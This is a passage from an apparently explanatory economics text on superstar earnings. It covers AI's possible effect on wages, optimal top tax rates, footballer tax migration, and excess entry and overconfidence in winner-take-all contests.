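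*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about wages because it assumes that AI can replace some workers. In its model, these workers are perfect substitutes for AI, so their wage has to match the price of AI. As AI becomes more productive, that price falls and their wage falls with it, which widens the gap between them and other workers. Some of them find work producing AI, but not enough to offset the loss. The two forecasts differ mainly in whether less skilled workers use AI or compete with it.

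Even if wages become more equal, total income may not. Leigh expects novices to catch up with experienced colleagues while the owners of capital gain most, because when AI takes over a task, the income from it goes to whoever owns the AI and the computers it runs on. Many businesses now rent AI from a few suppliers, which could charge the whole economy for access. Those suppliers would resemble the innovators in Korinek and Ng's model.

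How much of the gains from AI the companies selling it can keep depends on competition. Ide and Talamàs assume that every firm can rent the same AI for no more than the AI agents could earn by working alone, and in their model workers' total income rises. If one company had a much better model than any rival, it could charge a premium, as a star singer does, and sell to the whole economy.

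## What superstar pay implies for taxes and career choice

The best tax rate on superstar pay depends on how strongly stars respond to taxes, and on whether their extra earnings are new value or money that someone else would have received. A star singer whose pay is mostly rent would keep singing even if the government took most of it, which is a reason to tax it heavily. However, a higher tax also makes it less worthwhile to practise for years and tour constantly, which may be how she became a star.

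### The standard formula for the top rate

Imagine a top tax rate of 50% on income above $1 million. If the Pareto exponent is 2, the people who pay it earn $2 million on average. Raising the rate to 51% would collect another $10,000 from each of them if nobody changed their behaviour. However, they now keep 49 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, or 2% less. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of earnings, which is the percentage change in earnings when the share people keep changes by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, earnings fall by 0.5%, or $10,000, which costs the government about $5,000 in tax. The increase still raises revenue, but the loss grows with the tax rate and cancels out the gain at

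top rate = 1/(1 + aε),

where a is the Pareto exponent and ε is the elasticity. In this example the rate is 67%. That rate collects the most revenue, so it is best only for a government that attaches no value to an extra dollar in the hands of top earners. Any other government would choose a lower one.

### Why common elasticities are too low

*The Taxation of Superstars* (Scheuer and Werning, 2016) adds an assignment model to the standard theory of income tax. It shows that the standard formula for optimal tax rates still holds, but that common estimates of the elasticity of earnings with respect to taxes are too low for superstars.

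In an ordinary job, pay is roughly proportional to effort, which here includes training and anything else that makes a worker more productive. In a superstar market, someone who improves also moves to a larger hall or company, so pay rises more steeply. Suppose it rises with effort to the power of 1.5. A worker who would reduce her effort by 0.25% in an ordinary job if she kept 1% less of her pay would reduce it by about 0.29% in the superstar market, because doing less also moves her to a smaller hall or company, where effort earns less. Her pay would fall 1.5 times as much as her effort, or about 0.43%.

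Researchers can easily miss this larger response if they study temporary tax changes, which give people no time to move to a bigger job, or ordinary workers, whose behavior reveals little about stars. Comparisons of whole countries have a different problem. If a tax rise makes all executives work less, companies bear part of the loss through lower profits, so executives' pay falls by less than the value of the lost work.

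The correction for superstar effects can be large. The economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez used an elasticity of 0.25 and a Pareto exponent of 1.5, which give a top rate of 73%. Scheuer and Werning calculate that if this elasticity ignores superstar effects, the right figure is 0.4, which lowers the rate to 62%. With Gabaix and Landier's figures for chief executives, where the exponent is 3, the correction lowers the rate from 57% to 25%.

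That last result is too sensitive to its inputs to guide policy. Under the same assumptions, an initial elasticity of 0.20 gives a corrected rate of 40%, and 0.30 gives 10%. Few studies can measure an elasticity that precisely. Scheuer and Werning also find that if a manager's effect on a company grows only half as strongly with its size, the rate is 45% instead of 25%.

Their analysis shows that steady working hours are poor evidence that taxes are harmless. Where the best managers are almost equally good, a tiny change in effort can move one of them past many rivals. In their example based on chief executives, the response of effort to taxes shrinks to zero towards the top, but the response of earnings does not.

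### Why superstar technology may leave the best rate unchanged

A new technology that creates superstars also makes pay more unequal, which pushes up the best tax rate, so the technology doesn't necessarily call for lower taxes. The table compares an ordinary market with one where the same people's pay rises with effort to the power of 1.5.

| | Ordinary market | Superstar market | Superstar market, with the old elasticity |
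|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto exponent | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Elasticity of earnings | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Top rate that raises the most revenue | 57% | 57% | 70% |

The steeper pay schedule magnifies the effects of skill and taxes on pay by the same factor, about 1.7 here. The exponent falls by that factor and the elasticity rises by it, so their product stays the same. A government that noticed the greater inequality but kept using the old elasticity would raise the rate from 57% to 70%, which is too high. Even at 57%, it would collect more from the stars because they earn more.

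This neutrality result requires people's skills and preferences to stay the same when the technology arrives. In an ordinary job, a given percentage change in the share of pay that people keep must always change their effort by the same percentage. The government must give no weight to top earners' gains before or after the technology arrives, and it must be free to choose the best tax on profits separately. Finally, competition must pay each person what her extra effort adds to output, with no gain or loss to anyone else.

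The elasticity also depends partly on the tax system. Scheuer and Slemrod (2020) point out in *Taxation and the Superrich* that people respond less to tax rates when the government taxes more kinds of income and enforces the rules better. Closing a loophole can therefore raise the best top tax rate without any change in technology.

### Bargaining and the choice of profession

Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva assume that executives can raise their pay by bargaining harder as well as by working harder. Consider a tax rise that lowers an executive's pay by $100,000. If she has worked less, that output is gone. If $60,000 of the fall comes from less bargaining, that money stays with shareholders and colleagues. Counting their gain changes the formula to

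top rate = (1 + aε_b)/(1 + aε),

where ε_b is the part of the elasticity that comes from bargaining. With an exponent of 1.5 and an elasticity of 0.5, the top rate is 57% if the whole response is real work. Piketty and his co-authors attribute 0.3 of the 0.5 to bargaining, which raises the rate to 83%.

The 0.3 is the weakest part of their case. They base it largely on their finding that countries that cut top tax rates did not grow significantly faster, but too many other things affect growth for this comparison to separate bargaining from work precisely. *Optimal Top Tax Rates*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, cites more recent models that include incentives to acquire skills and develop new ideas. In those models, the rate that raises the most revenue in the long run is between 22% and 49%. Scheuer and Werning leave bargaining out on purpose, so their result does not contradict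 the 83% figure. Which result applies depends on how much of top pay comes at other people's expense, and that probably differs between a recording star and an executive with a weak board.

High earners can also harm or benefit people outside their own company. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2015) estimate from earlier research that each dollar earned in finance costs the rest of society about 33 cents, while each dollar earned in research benefits it by $9.28. They also note that more than twice as many men from Harvard's classes of 1969 to 1972 went into academia as into finance, but in the classes twenty years later, finance was 50% more common than academia.

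In a simplified version of the model, a talented person can earn $1.9 million in finance or law, where each dollar she earns costs others 24 cents, or $400,000 in engineering, research or teaching, where each dollar she earns benefits others by $2.67. Leaving finance or law for one of these jobs would reduce her pay by $1.5 million and make others about $1.5 million better off in total. A tax would have to take roughly all of the extra pay in finance or law to make her account for this effect on others. But the same tax would discourage highly paid researchers from working. If nobody could change profession, the best top rate would be −17%, a subsidy. Balancing the two effects gives a top rate of 24%, and the full model, with more professions, gives about 35%. These rates are chosen only for efficiency, with no weight on reducing inequality.

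Even the best income tax in the full model improves welfare by only 1.2% compared with no correction at all, because it taxes a trader and a researcher with the same income the same amount. A subsidy for research would improve welfare by more than 40 times as much. But the estimates of benefits and harms are very uncertain. Halving or doubling one input at a time gives top tax rates from 15% to 34% in the simplified model. The study supports the conclusion that pay is a poor guide to a career's value to society more strongly than it supports any particular tax rate.

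### Footballers who move to lower taxes

Stars can also avoid a tax by leaving the country. Football provides unusually good evidence of this because players must live near their clubs, so they usually pay tax where they play. European rules limited the number of foreign players a team could field until 1995, when the European Court of Justice ended the limit for European players in the Bosman ruling.

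Kleven, Landais and Saez (2012), in *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars*, followed first-league football players in 14 countries from 1985 to 2008. From 2004, a Spanish scheme named after David Beckham let foreigners who moved to Spain pay a flat tax of 24% instead of a top rate of up to 45%. The proportion of top foreign players in Spain's league then rose compared with a weighted average of similar leagues, mainly Italy's. Among foreigners who had never played in Spain before, the share playing there rose by about half. It did not visibly change among those who had played there five to ten years earlier and so could not use the scheme. This contrast suggests that the tax cut caused the increase, although the estimates are too imprecise to show a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

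Across all 14 countries, the elasticity was about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for domestic ones. If the share of pay that players keep after tax rose by 10%, the number of foreign players would rise by about 10%, but the number of domestic players who stay would rise by only 1.5%. If migration were the only response, the tax rate that raises the most revenue would be 1/(1 + elasticity), or 50% for foreign players and 87% for domestic ones.

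These figures overstate the revenue from low taxes on foreigners, because a squad has a limited number of places. Kleven and colleagues found that tax cuts attracted the best foreigners, who displaced weaker foreigners and domestic players. A newcomer who earns €1 million and is taxed at 24% pays €240,000. If he replaces a Spanish player who earned €400,000, was taxed at 43% and now moves abroad, Spain loses €172,000 in tax from that player, so its net gain is only €68,000.

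Most high earners are less mobile than footballers. A Danish tax scheme for well-paid foreigners drew a much larger response in sport and entertainment than in other industries, so the football estimates are best read as an upper limit. *Do European Top Earners React to Labour Taxation Through Migration* likewise questions whether results from a few star occupations apply to all top earners. Countries can also reduce the incentive to move. If all of Europe charged the same rate, a footballer could not cut his tax by moving from Italy to Spain. For this reason, *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) warns against treating estimates of mobility as a general argument for less redistribution.

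### Too many contestants

High taxes could do some good if large prizes attract too many people to winner-take-all markets. Frank and Cook argue that the prizes do, because each person who enters considers her own chance of winning but not how much she reduces everyone else's.

In a simple example, anyone can earn $50,000 as a teacher or try to become a singer, but people don't know in advance how well they will sing. Each singer's work is worth between $0 and $5 million to the public, with every value equally likely, and everyone listens only to the best singer. Each additional singer raises the chance that one of them is excellent, but by less than the one before.

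| Number of singers | Expected value of the best singer's work | Value added by the last entrant | Average pay if the winner gets the full value | Average pay if the winner gets only her lead over the runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | $4.5 million | $55,600 | $500,000 | $55,600 |
| 10 | $4.55 million | $45,500 | $455,000 | $45,500 |
| 99 | $4.95 million | $505 | $50,000 | $505 |

The best number of singers is nine, because a tenth would add less than the $50,000 she could produce as a teacher. But if the winner gets the full value of her work, people keep entering until there are 99 singers. The last one expects to earn $50,000 but adds only $505, and the rest comes from reducing the other singers' chances of winning. Together the 99 singers give up $4.95 million of teaching, as much as the best singer's work is worth. Dividing the same prize more evenly, for instance through a different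 royalty rule, would not reduce the number of singers if entrants care only about average pay.

The last column follows Rosen's model of pure joint consumption. In that model, average pay equals what the last entrant adds, so exactly nine people enter. Very unequal pay alone therefore does not prove that a market attracts too many people. Too many enter when winning pays more than the winner adds, which can happen when a contest has a fixed prize or when popularity makes one of several equally good singers a star.

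The two cases call for opposite tax policies. If the winner gets the full value, a 90% tax on the prize reduces the number of singers from 99 to nine and eliminates the waste. If she gets only her lead, the same tax reduces the number from nine to two. The expected value of the best singer's work then falls to $3.3 million, and society loses about $800,000 after counting the extra teaching.

Rivals can also waste resources after they enter. If two equally able players compete for $1 million, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of their total spending on coaching, each will spend $250,000. Together they spend half the prize, but their chances are still even. With ten such rivals, total spending rises to $900,000. Coaching may make the match better to watch, but Frank and Cook's argument is hardest to rebut for this kind of spending.

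### What the contests are good for

Defenders reply that such contests discover talent. In the example, a single singer's work would be worth $2.5 million on average, compared with $4.5 million for the best of nine. That gain justifies a good deal of failure, but not 99 entrants. Consumers also benefit, because when nine people enter and the winner can charge only for her lead over the runner-up, she earns $500,000 on average and the public keeps the other $4 million of value.

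Many entrants also enjoy the work. If singing is worth an extra $20,000 a year to each of them, the best number of singers rises from nine to 12, and the number who enter when the winner gets the full value rises from 99 to about 165. Enjoyment can make it sensible to accept low average pay, but it does not remove the crowding. It also limits how much a tax on prizes can reduce entry, since the tax does not deter people who mainly want to sing.

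### Do entrants overestimate their chances?

The example assumes that the singers know their odds. If each thought she was twice as likely to win as she really was, 199 would enter when the winner gets the full value, and they would earn $25,000 on average, half what they could earn as teachers. When the winner gets only her lead, the same mistake would raise the number of entrants from nine to 13.

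The best-known experimental evidence is in Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo's *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Participants chose whether to enter a market where the highest-ranked entrants shared a prize and the others lost money. More people entered when rank depended on skill at a quiz or puzzles than when it was random. The difference was largest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. Most entrants expected to make a profit themselves but expected entrants as a group to lose money. The volunteers seem to have forgotten that their rivals had also volunteered because they thought they were good.

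Business founders show similar optimism. In a 1988 paper, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg reported a survey of nearly 3,000 new American business owners. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, but only 39% gave a business like theirs such good odds. Some may have known something favourable about their own plans, but probably not so many.

These studies involve small stakes or ordinary businesses, so they do not show how much overconfidence adds to the number of aspiring singers or athletes. Some people may also knowingly accept poor odds, as lottery players do, because they value a small chance of a very large prize. People considering such a career should look at the average earnings of everyone who tried it, including those who gave up. With 99 singers in the example, the winner earns $4.95 million and the other 98 earn nothing, so the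 average is $50,000.
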